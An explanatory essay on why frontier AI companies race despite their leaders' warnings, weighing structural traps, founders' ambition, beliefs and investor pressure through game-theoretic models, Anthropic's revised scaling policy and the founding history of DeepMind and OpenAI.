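# Why AI companies race: structural traps, founders' ambition, ideology and investor pressure

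## What racing means and what would count as explaining it

A few companies, mostly in the United States but also in China, are competing to develop the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models. Journalists, researchers and the companies' own staff commonly call this the AI race. Several of the people leading it have said publicly that the technology could cause a catastrophe. Shortly before co-founding OpenAI in 2015, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%". Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, put the chance of something going badly wrong at the scale of civilization at 10 to 25 percent. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online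 supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, includes all three remarks alongside bridge engineers' standard of less than one chance in 100,000 of serious structural failure over fifty years.

AI companies have kept building despite their leaders' warnings. In January 2026 Amodei warned of a "real danger" of civilization-level damage, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). By September both he and Altman were calling for slower development, Huo (2026) reported for NPR in *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down*. Umoh (2026), in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, asked what it means to give such a warning while competing to make the same technology more powerful. One common explanation is that the companies are caught in a trap, in which each would stop if the others did. Other explanations point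 to the founders' ambition or beliefs, or to the companies' investors.

Frontier companies, which develop the most capable general models, differ widely in who runs them and who funds them. Altman runs OpenAI, whose backers include Microsoft and the Japanese investment group SoftBank. Amodei runs Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021. Much of Anthropic's earlier capital came from Amazon and Google, and it first sold shares to the public on November 19, 2026, in what the Associated Press called the biggest such offering ever. Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, which Google's parent company, Alphabet, owns and funds. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta, where advertising revenue pays for most of the AI work. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and later left, heads SpaceX and, through it, SpaceXAI, which began as the separate company xAI. In China, Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek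 with money from High-Flyer, a hedge fund he had co-founded.

### Racing and being in a race

A company is racing if it develops AI faster, or with less caution, than it would choose to without rivals, or than it says is safe. The first criterion requires inference, because nobody can observe how fast OpenAI would move if Anthropic and Google didn't exist. The second requires only comparing what a company says is safe with what it does. It applies whatever the cause, so a company that exceeds the pace it calls safe because its founder is impatient is also racing, even if no rival pushed it.

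Rating the danger as serious does not by itself show that a company is racing. A chief executive might believe that AI carries a 20 percent risk of disaster and that going slower would not change that risk. Amodei held something like this view about earlier models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the pause some people proposed in 2023 made little sense at the time, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the risks that mattered. He had since changed his mind. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, and that companies now had to improve their models more slowly. A chief executive who says this and does not slow down is racing by his own standard. It is harder to show from Amodei's words alone that Anthropic was racing before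 2026, and the answer depends more on what the company would have done without rivals.

A company can also race when its incentives don't favour racing. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) compares this to chess champions who play each other aggressively at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. They are playing chess, but in an important sense the event is not a chess tournament, and any player who wants a prize has picked the wrong strategy. Similarly, the fact that many companies are building AI very fast doesn't show that their incentives favour speed, and Grace thinks it is far from clear that going fast is their best selfish move. The title refers to cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies do the same, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers.

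Grace cares about the distinction because people use the race to justify moving fast even when this does very serious harm to others. They also use it to justify giving up on agreements with rivals, because they assume incentives prevent those rivals from changing course. Both justifications fail if the incentives do not reward speed.

The distinction also affects what could explain the behaviour. The structural account requires the incentives to be real, whereas ambition, belief or investors could produce the same haste even when the incentives favour patience. In an intermediate case, leaders go fast because they wrongly think that speed benefits them. The cause would then be a mistake about the incentives, which better information might partly correct. Whether speed is beneficial also depends on what one counts as the prize. Going first may bring a company high revenue over two years but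 leave it far worse off over twenty, if the winner is among those harmed.

### Structure, agency and the substitution test

The terms "structure" and "agency" come from social science. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, observed that analysts had mostly sorted AI risks into misuse and accidents, two categories that direct attention to the last step in a causal chain. This view focuses on agency, because it assumes that changing the behaviour of the malicious user or the careless engineer would make the harm much less likely. A structural perspective assumes that in many situations, changing one agent's behaviour would leave the level of risk about the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set the snow moving.

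Their main example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigations later showed that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the emergency brake off because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look worse than competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the unit. More capable engineers might have helped, but the pressure would have remained, and part of it came from inside the company. Like most cases, this one has mixed causes. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, by Whittlestone and a colleague, recommends treating structure as a perspective on any risk, since the same event can have structural causes and also involve incompetence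 or malice.

The substitution test makes the contrast easier to apply by considering whether the outcome would change if a different person, belief or source of money were in the same position. Suppose a city bus arrives twenty minutes late every weekday. If it is still late with another driver, the cause is more likely to be the timetable or the traffic. If it now runs on time, the first driver was probably the cause. For an AI company, the test is to imagine a different chief executive, or the same one with different convictions or more patient investors, hold everything else fixed, and consider whether the company would slow down. If the structural account is right, none of these changes would make much difference, but removing the company's rivals would.

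The choice of substitute matters. A monk in charge of OpenAI would probably slow it down, but this tells us little, because no board would appoint one. *How much does Trump matter?*, published in The Strategist, describes a stricter test of how far individual presidents shaped the rise of American power, which replaces each president with the most plausible contender. For an AI company, the substitute would be the executive most likely to have got the job otherwise. That person may well be just as ambitious, since ambition helps people get such jobs. The result is still a judgement, because nobody can re-run the same situation with a different leader, as a contributor to the political science site Good Authority points out. The same writer expects leaders to make the most difference when a situation leaves several reasonable options open, so we also need to find out how many options an AI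 company has.

### Three questions and four accounts

Why AI companies race is really three questions, which can have different answers. These are why they build such systems at all, why they build them this fast, and why they do so with this little caution. Amodei supports building AI for its benefits, above all in medicine, and because he fears that authoritarian powers would otherwise hold the technology. The benefits do not determine how fast to build, and he calls building too fast reckless. The fear of authoritarian powers is a reason for speed, since a country that wants to be first has to stay ahead of the one it fears. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) distinguishes whether to build AI from how to build it. He also concedes a tension in his own strategy, because a leading company can do more to get others to adopt good safety practices, but being ahead also accelerates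 the field.

Caution is also separate from speed. A company can spend more on testing its models without slowing their release, or move slowly and still test badly. According to Huo, researchers who spoke to NPR complained that the leading companies were too focused on racing to build more capable and autonomous systems while safety fell behind. A slower pace would address that complaint only if the companies used the time for safety work.

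Each of the four accounts has a strong form.

In a structural trap, every company would prefer that all of them hold back, but each does better by going ahead. A company that slowed down alone would lose customers, researchers and influence, while its rivals would continue the dangerous work. Even careful and well-meaning leaders would therefore race. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement by 1,171 employees of frontier companies, describes this competitive pressure.

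The ambition account traces racing to particular leaders' wish for control, status or a place in history. On this account, a few founders wanted to be first badly enough to accept risks that other competent executives would have refused. By founding rival companies, they also created much of the competition that they now describe as beyond their control.

On the belief account, people race to build AI because they believe fast development is good or obligatory. They may believe, for instance, that every year of delay means deaths AI could have prevented, or that machines would be worthy successors to humanity. People who sincerely hold such a belief think delay is wrong, and they would keep racing even if their investors told them to slow down.

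On the investor account, companies race because of those who supply their capital, including shareholders, lenders and the cloud companies that provide computing power. Frontier models are so expensive that a chief executive who chose caution over growth would lose the funding or the job. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accordingly describes a handful of companies competing to "win market share and attract investor cash".

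A single remark can support several of these accounts. In June 2025, Musk explained why he had entered the field after years of warnings, saying that AI was "happening whether I do it or not" and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator. The first reason is a premise of the structural account, while the second is a personal preference that someone else in his place might not share. Neither explains why he would build quickly once he had decided to build. According to Quartz, Amodei's January 2026 essay used the word "trap" for the trillions of dollars at stake in AI, which fits the investor account about as well as the structural one.

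There is a puzzle only if the leaders mean what they say about the danger. In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, a post on a personal blog, Trent (2026) dismisses Anthropic's talk of existential risk as marketing. If so, we need to explain why the companies issue warnings, but their decision to build AI needs no special explanation. Marketing seems too simple an explanation for warnings like Altman's, which came before OpenAI had anything to sell. However, *Making Sense of the Death Race* includes the suspicion that such talk attracted worried funders even in 2015.

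The same supplement suggests that many leaders may accept the arguments in the abstract without feeling what they imply. People in the field have grown used to levels of risk that would horrify a civil engineer, and founders tend to overestimate their chances of success. On this view, the cynical game-theoretic answer, that someone else will build it anyway so one might as well get rich first, is partly true but is not the main factor at most of the companies. The supplement concedes that these are guesses about other people's minds. If they are right, ordinary overconfidence causes some of the racing, which leaves less for the four accounts to explain.

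### When two explanations compete

The structural account and the ambition account can both be true. The philosopher Alan Garfinkel's *Forms of Explanation* (1981) shows why with a classroom example, which Haslanger's *What is a (Social) Structural Explanation?* (2015) works through. A teacher grades fifty students on a curve, having decided beforehand on one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs. Mary gets the A. Her writing an original and thoughtful final does not adequately explain this, since several students could have done that but only one could get the A. A better explanation is that she wrote the best final in the class. But explaining why only one student got an A requires mentioning the curve, and facts about Mary do not help.

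For Garfinkel, an explanation answers a question that sets up a contrast, such as why Mary and not Bob got an A, or why Mary got an A and not a B. Two explanations with different contrasts are not rivals, so both can be correct. Ambition could well explain why Altman, and not some other entrepreneur, leads one of the companies at the front. Competition could explain why several companies are all going fast when their leaders say they would prefer a slower pace.

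Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit defended a similar tolerance about levels of detail in *In Defense of Explanatory Ecumenism* (1992), which disputes the common assumption that a more fine-grained explanation is better, other things being equal. The review article *Social structural explanation* retells their example of someone heating a closed flask of water until it cracks. One explanation traces the particular molecules whose collisions broke the glass. Another is that the water had reached boiling point in a closed flask. Only the second shows that the flask would have cracked even if those molecules had moved differently. If competition acts on AI companies as heat acts on the flask, then a given founder's ambition, like those molecules, did help cause the race, but something else would have caused it if that ambition had been absent.

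The review article also describes structures that produce an outcome by shaping what people believe. Competition might push a reluctant executive to go faster, or over some years it might persuade the executive that speed is a duty. In the second case, the belief account would correctly identify the immediate cause, and the structural account would correctly explain where the belief came from.

Explanations compete when they answer the same question and disagree about what would have happened otherwise. If one person says OpenAI would have slowed down under its next most likely chief executive, and another says it would have kept the same speed, they cannot both be right, even if we allow explanations at several levels. The substitution test is meant for such disagreements. It may give different answers for speed and caution, since another chief executive might have built models at nearly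 the same rate but tested them much more carefully.

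## The structural trap, premise by premise

The best-known statement of the structural account is Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). Alexander takes the name from a poem by Allen Ginsberg, in which the demon Moloch stands for whatever keeps people building prisons and smokestacks when they could have had something better. The essay imagines a country with two rules: everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must help kill anyone who breaks either rule. Every citizen hates this system, and an outsider can easily see that they should all stop at once, but each citizen keeps up the shocks because the others would kill anyone who stopped first.

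The essay also describes a clothing manufacturer that might like to pay workers more, but would then have to charge more than its rivals and go bankrupt. In another example, on an island with too little food, rats that spend all their time foraging leave more descendants than rats that also make art, until no rat makes art. In each case, competitors can gain an advantage by sacrificing something they value, but once they have all done so, they have lost both the advantage and what they sacrificed. For AI companies, this would mean sacrificing caution for a more capable model.

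The rats and the manufacturer get there by different routes. The rats make no decision, and the artistic ones simply die out. The manufacturer foresees bankruptcy and chooses low wages to avoid it. Cautious AI companies could die out too, but this depends on how much slack they have, and Alexander names spare resources as one of the things that keep such traps from closing. Alphabet could pay for Google DeepMind through several bad years out of its advertising revenue, while OpenAI relies much more on outside capital. The usual argument about AI therefore concerns choice, and it has four premises and a conclusion:

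1. A company gains a great deal by being first to build much more capable AI.
2. If haste causes a disaster, everyone suffers, including the companies that held back.
3. No company can bind its rivals to hold back.
4. Every company would prefer all of them holding back to all of them going ahead.
5. So each company goes ahead, and they all race.

Companies might still race if the fourth premise were false, but they would not be trapped, because they would be getting what they want.

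### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of part of this argument, in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

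A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI succeeds, where *e* is what the paper calls enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A team could mind losing without hating its rivals. It might want the revenue, its founder might want to be first, or it might fear what a rival would do with the AI.

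Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning rather than letting a rival win is worth *s* × *e*, so the team gains *εse*/*μ*. But it would have won one time in *n* anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of *ε*, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

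*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

and if this comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

Suppose *μ* is 2, so that capability can vary twice as much as safety. Two teams with an enmity of 1 take every precaution, and there is no risk of disaster. With five such teams, safety falls to 0.4 and the risk is 60 percent. If the five teams have an enmity of only 0.5, the risk falls to 20 percent. With no enmity, the risk is zero for any number of teams.

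More surprisingly, the risk goes up when the teams know more about their capabilities. If each team knows its own capability but not the others', weak teams gamble on low safety while strong ones are more careful. With two teams, *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1, this raises the risk from zero to about 33 percent. The risk rises to about 42 percent if both teams know both capabilities. The stronger team then always wins, but its safety level is only Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead in capability, so a narrow lead leaves little room for safety. If it took more care than that, the weaker team would have an incentive to reduce its own safety and overtake.

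There are exceptions. When enmity is low and skipping precautions does more to help a team win than capability does, it can be safer for teams to know each other's capability than for each to know only its own. And when teams know only their own capability, adding more teams can reduce the risk if capability matters enough, because a weak team that skips precautions is then less likely to win. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought that real researchers were close to knowing nothing about their own position, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Today companies can test each other's models as soon as they are released, which puts them closer to the most dangerous case, although they can't see their rivals' unreleased models.

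The model assumes that somebody will build the AI and that no team can choose not to compete. It can therefore explain why companies in a race take too little care, but not why they are racing.

### Prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt or deadlock

A simpler model covers that choice. It has two companies, and each can build or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 0. If one builds, its AI has a probability *p* of being misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend, in which case both companies get the doom payoff, *D*. Otherwise the builder gets the winner's payoff, *W*, and the other gets the loser's payoff, *L*. If both build, each is equally likely to finish first, and the winner's AI is misaligned with probability *p*.

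A company that builds alone can expect (1 − *p*)*W* + *pD*. Since *D* is negative, this is better than mutual restraint only if

*p* < *W*/(*W* + |*D*|),

where |*D*| is the size of the loss. If winning is worth 100 and doom costs 900, the threshold is 10 percent. The table shows what a company can expect in three cases, all with *W* = 100 and *D* = −900.

| Loser's payoff and risk | Both hold back | Builds alone | Holds back alone | Both build | Game |
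|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *L* = −100, *p* = 5% | 0 | 50 | −140 | −45 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| *L* = −100, *p* = 20% | 0 | −100 | −260 | −180 | Stag hunt |
| *L* = −20, *p* = 1% | 0 | 90 | −28.8 | 30.6 | Deadlock |

At a risk of 5 percent, a company does better by building, whether or not its rival does. It gets 50 instead of 0 if the rival holds back, and −45 instead of −140 if the rival builds. Both companies therefore build and get −45, although they would each get 0 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the only one of the three games in which the conclusion follows from the premises without further assumptions.

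At 20 percent, a company that expects its rival to hold back should do the same, because it would now lose 100 by building alone. It should still build if it expects the rival to build. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone. The companies will race if they distrust each other, but neither has any reason to break an agreement that it believes the other will keep.

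How much trust they need depends on the size of the risk. At a risk of 20 percent, a company should hold back if it thinks there is more than about a 44 percent chance that its rival will hold back too. At a risk of 11 percent, just above the threshold, it would need to be about 90 percent sure, so some stag hunts are nearly as hard to escape as a prisoner's dilemma.

The third case is a deadlock. The risk is only 1 percent, and losing the race isn't very bad, so both companies would rather race than have both hold back. Premise 4 is false here, and the companies would turn down even a perfectly enforceable agreement to stop.

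Grace (2022) reached a similar conclusion from different payoffs in *Let's think about slowing down AI*. In an ordinary arms race, a player loses one unit by building weapons, and the player with more weapons takes ten units from the other, so both should build. In what Grace calls a suicide race, any building destroys everything. Neither player should build, even if the other does, because building only adds to their loss. If building brings a 50 percent chance of destruction, each player should copy the other, as in a stag hunt.

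Grace also tried a more complicated model in which companies divide their effort between safety and capabilities, and safety work partly helps their rivals. In one example, unaligned AI has only a 7 percent chance of causing doom, and the rival puts no effort into safety. A company that puts all its effort into safety then has no chance of winning, but it should do so anyway, because half of its safety work carries over to the rival, and this is worth more than the lost chance of coming first. Grace admits that these models are probably not very good, but they cast doubt on the common assumption that a company must speed up because its rival has.

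### Wants and beliefs inside the payoffs

None of these numbers is simply a fact about the market. *W* includes whatever the people running a company want from winning. Suppose, in the 20 percent case, that both founders want to be first so badly that winning is worth 900 to each of them instead of 100. Each can then expect 140 from racing and 0 from mutual restraint. The stag hunt has become a deadlock, although the technology and the risk are the same. Someone who thought it acceptable for AI to replace humanity would assign a smaller loss to *D*, with a similar effect.

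Beliefs about *p* matter just as much, and two companies may hold different ones. Suppose one puts the risk at 5 percent and the other at 20 percent, with the payoffs in the first two rows of the table. The optimistic company will build whatever its rival does. The pessimistic company knows this and builds too, because it prefers −180 to −260. This can fairly be called a trap, since both companies would have preferred mutual restraint, but the optimist's belief keeps them in it.

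The model also treats *p* as fixed. In the second part of his essay on pacing, Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a set chance of disaster, because the risk depends on what developers and governments do. If so, racing could increase *p*, as it does in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. Suppose a lone builder runs a 5 percent risk but two companies racing run a 20 percent risk. With *L* = −100, a company whose rival is building gets −140 if it stays out and −180 if it joins in, so staying out is better. This game is usually called chicken, and each company wants to be the only one building. Joining is still the better choice if the risk when both race is below about 15.6 percent.

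The structural account therefore depends on the psychology of the companies' leaders. They must fear disaster enough, relative to how much they want to win, to prefer that everyone hold back. They must also either see an advantage in building while their rivals hold back or doubt that their rivals would. Replacing one such leader with another who thinks the same way would change little. If the leaders don't think this way, the ambition and belief accounts may explain more.

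Premise 3 also depends on governments. Shulman, who had worked on the 2013 model, commented on Sharpe (2025), *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, an essay about artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at almost any task. He wrote that the American and Chinese governments could each stop their own companies from racing recklessly if they believed in the danger and made it a priority. Competition between the two governments would make this harder. He worried that an American pause without China would narrow the American lead and leave less time for safety when it mattered most.

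Another commenter, Larks, suggested three ways a one-sided pause could turn out better than that. It could give the other country a large enough lead to be careful, reduce that country's reasons to hurry, or deprive it of models to copy. Shulman thought the first two less likely, and expected the gap to close even if the third was partly true. They disagreed about how a rival would respond, which the payoff table leaves out.

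### Safety policies that depend on rivals

If the structural account is right, companies should become less cautious when their rivals do. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, provides some evidence of this. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep the risks acceptable. The commitment did not depend on other developers doing the same.

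Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, attributes the change to "a collective action problem". Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. The company now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

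An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations. Two concern "highly capable" models, which roughly means models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or that dramatically accelerate AI progress.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This lasts only as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
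- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of that kind, it will match or exceed their overall level of risk reduction, and delay if it has to.
- If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

The appendix contains no firm promise to delay when a careless rival is close behind, the situation the structural account describes. Anthropic does say it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too. The first commitment closely resembles the result in *Racing to the Precipice*, where the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows.

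Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave the same reason for the change in an interview with Time, saying the company didn't think unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (PC Gamer, *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, 2026). A post titled *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), which gives its writer's views and not Anthropic's, points out that the policy had always allowed for this. Earlier versions warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones.

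Critics focused on what the company had given up. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), wrote that Anthropic was basically abandoning hard commitments and would now rely on its own judgement that the benefits of a release outweighed the risks, but he thought it more honest to break the commitments openly than silently later. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, confirmed that the pause commitment was gone but found that Anthropic had not weakened any safeguard already in place.

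So competition, by Anthropic's own account, changed what the company was willing to promise. It is harder to say whether competition has made its models less safe. Anthropic writes that the situation it fears, in which it would have to pause while careless rivals went ahead, has not yet arisen. A company that simply wanted to release more models would also have reason to blame its rivals. But Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models in late November 2026, although this is not a pause in developing them.

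In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project with compatible values that came close to building artificial general intelligence before it did. This promise would have worked against a race. In the terms of the 2013 model, OpenAI was promising to have no enmity towards a rival it trusted. By 2025, Sharpe was criticising the company for moving to erase the clause.

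### Valuable technologies that people held back

Grace argues, against the structural account, that the pressure to build valuable technologies is weaker than people assume. *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists technologies that probably have substantial economic value but whose development or adoption has been much slower than it could have been because of worries about safety or ethics. These include nuclear energy, fracking, geoengineering, genetically modified food and new recreational drugs. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. In the 1970s, biologists working on recombinant DNA organised a moratorium on some of their own experiments.

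Human genetic engineering is perhaps the example closest to a race. A country that used it widely might become more competitive, yet countries with very different cultures have barely pursued it. Grace knows of no explicit agreement between them. Chinese authorities imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies. Grace infers that countries can arrive at similar restrictions because they have similar interests or norms spread across borders.

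Some valuable technologies are slow to arrive even when nobody is trying to stop them. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but no one seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. Around 1930, bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans a year. Grace concludes that people make real choices about technology, and that the economic forces acting on them are often weak.

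One answer is that many of these cases lacked one of the premises. A drug company that stopped testing a strep A vaccine did not have to worry about American competitors, because the ban covered them too, so premise 3 was false. Human cloning takes a generation to produce benefits, which weakens premise 1. Sharpe uses cloning and several arms treaties to argue that AI is not inevitable either, but concedes that the comparisons are imperfect. AI development would probably be harder to monitor than missile silos, safe and dangerous systems use much of the same hardware and data, and the economic and military incentives may be far larger.

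The penicillin example has a different weakness. Penicillin went undeveloped for a decade, which shows that people can overlook a large opportunity, but nobody is overlooking AI. The companies and their investors are already spending hundreds of billions of dollars on it.

Grace's list still undermines the inference from "this technology is very valuable" to "someone will inevitably build it as fast as possible". Restraint has been common where regulators had authority over everyone in a field, or where scientists and the public shared a strong aversion. AI companies have had few such limits. To explain why, we may need to look at both what their leaders and investors wanted and how much the technology was worth.

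### Disagreement about the odds

Matthew Barnett, another commenter on Sharpe's essay, denied that AI companies face a coordination problem at all. In a tragedy of the commons, a factory profits from polluting a river while other people suffer most of the harm. But an AI that caused human extinction, Barnett argued, would also kill the engineers and investors who built it, and the main benefits of AI, such as higher incomes and earlier medical breakthroughs, would be widely shared. He concluded that each company already has reason to weigh most of the harms and benefits to society.

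Barnett draws on a model by the economist Chad Jones, in which society chooses how far to pursue AI by weighing faster economic growth against a risk of extinction. People who disagree about the size of the risk, or about how much growth matters, will choose different policies. On this view, companies go fast because their leaders think the risk is worth taking, and others are alarmed because they judge the odds or the stakes differently.

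Some people openly prefer speed. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) supports acceleration largely because it could bring faster medical progress and greater prosperity to the billions of people alive today. If people with this view ran every frontier company, premise 4 would be false and the companies would be in a deadlock.

In the payoff model, a company whose rival is going to build anyway faces the doom term *pD* whether it joins in or holds back, so the term cancels when the company compares its two options. Barnett's argument about shared costs leaves this out. The remaining gain from joining is (1 − *p*)(*W* − *L*)/2, which is positive as long as winning is better than losing and doom is not certain. Executives who are terrified of dying in a catastrophe may therefore find that this fear gives them no reason to stop.

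A company has a reason to stop if its own entry makes a catastrophe more likely, but it need only count the increase. If it thinks its rivals have already created a 15 percent risk, and that it would raise this to 16 percent, it has to weigh one percentage point of added risk against everything it would lose by falling behind. If five companies reason this way, the total increase can be much larger than any of them would have accepted on its own. The profits are also less widely shared than the medical benefits, since a company slightly ahead of its competitors may earn enormous sums while one slightly behind goes bankrupt.

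Disagreement about the odds can also lead to a trap, as the example of the optimist and the pessimist showed. Barnett's account and the structural account differ most clearly on what companies would do if they could all slow down together. If company leaders are content with the gamble, as Barnett argues, they have no reason to campaign for a general slowdown. In May 2025, when he was writing, frontier companies showed little sign of doing so, which counted in favour of his view.

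Amodei's and Altman's later calls for a slowdown fit the structural account better, though Barnett's account could also explain them. Amodei had changed his mind about slowing down, and someone who comes to see the risk as higher can move from a deadlock into a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt even if the competition stays the same. If that is what happened, the companies were not trapped in 2023 but may be now.

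## Founders' ambition

Ambition here means wanting to be the one who builds or controls the most powerful AI. People easily confuse it with greed, a belief that AI is good, or fear of a rival. One way to distinguish these motives is by what would satisfy them. A greedy founder should be content with a large shareholding in whichever company wins. A founder who thinks AI will do great good should be pleased if someone else builds it sooner, and one who fears a particular rival should be relieved if a trustworthy third party gets there first. None of these outcomes would satisfy an ambitious founder.

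One explanation for the race is the ambition of the few people who make the decisions at AI companies. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, holds a majority of the votes at Meta. Nobody forced these people to enter the field. In 2015 Sam Altman was running Y Combinator (YC), a firm that invests in start-ups, and Elon Musk already had Tesla and SpaceX. Several AI companies exist partly because one leader was unwilling to leave the technology to another. If this explanation is right, different leaders would have produced a race that was slower or had fewer companies in it. The evidence that there would have been fewer companies is considerably better than the evidence that the race would have been slower.

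### From DeepMind to OpenAI

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, when hardly anyone in industry was trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), so rivalry cannot explain the first founding. According to 1843's *DeepMind and Google*, the company raised £2 million, £1.4 million of it from the investor Peter Thiel, and Google bought it in January 2014 for $600 million. Elon Musk had bought shares before the sale. He said he wanted "to just keep an eye on what's going on", and later claimed that he had tried to outbid Google, according to a profile of Hassabis by the private bank LGT.

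Hassabis hoped to make powerful AI safer by gathering the best developers into a single team. Sebastian Mallaby's biography of him, *The Infinity Machine*, treats the founding of OpenAI as the end of that hope. In a passage quoted in the LessWrong post *Book review*, Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman attend a meeting of DeepMind's safety board, hear the company's plans and then use them to "double-cross" Hassabis. The passage is a sympathetic biographer's account of how Hassabis saw these events.

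Many of the emails between Altman and Musk became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects many of them. On May 25, 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that "almost definitely not" was his answer to whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. Since it would probably happen anyway, he thought it might be good for "someone other than Google to do it first." He suggested that YC start a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a nonprofit holding the technology for the world. Musk thought the idea was probably worth a conversation.

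Taken literally, Altman's email expressed his fear of a rival. He wrote "someone other than Google", which could have meant someone else besides him. But a month later he proposed that he, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz, govern the project. Its mission would be to create the first general AI, and where it wasn't obvious how to use the technology for the good of the world, "the 5 of us would decide". He also suggested holding back a public letter about regulation until the project was under way. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

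OpenAI began competing with DeepMind before it had built anything. Musk wanted to announce a funding commitment of $1 billion because he thought $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. On launch day in December 2015, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to OpenAI's new staff, and he asked Musk to approve raises of $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Two months later Musk wrote that "Deepmind is causing me extreme mental stress", and that it would be very bad news if a company with its "one mind to rule the world philosophy" won. He wanted OpenAI to have a "high sense of urgency".

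At the trial in 2026, Musk gave a simpler explanation. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports his testimony that he and Google's co-founder Larry Page had quarrelled about the risks of AI, and that OpenAI existed because Page had called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over digital life. The quarrel may well have persuaded Musk to take part, but it doesn't explain why Altman, who wrote the May email, wanted such a project.

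### The negotiations of 2017

By 2017 OpenAI's leaders had concluded that they would need billions of dollars' worth of computing power, more than they expected to raise in donations. They and Musk discussed setting up a for-profit company but disagreed about who would run it. In a blog post disputing Musk's lawsuit, which reproduces much of the correspondence, OpenAI (2024) says that Musk demanded a majority of the shares, full control and the job of chief executive. His email of September 13 partly confirms this. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but he expected this to change quickly as the board grew to perhaps sixteen members, which would leave him with about 25 percent of the influence.

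A week later Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote to Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and his co-founder Greg Brockman. Musk had told them that he did not want to control the final AGI, but they wrote that the negotiation had shown them that "absolute control is extremely important to you". OpenAI's purpose was to "avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Hassabis could create one, so they argued that it made no sense to set up a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to.

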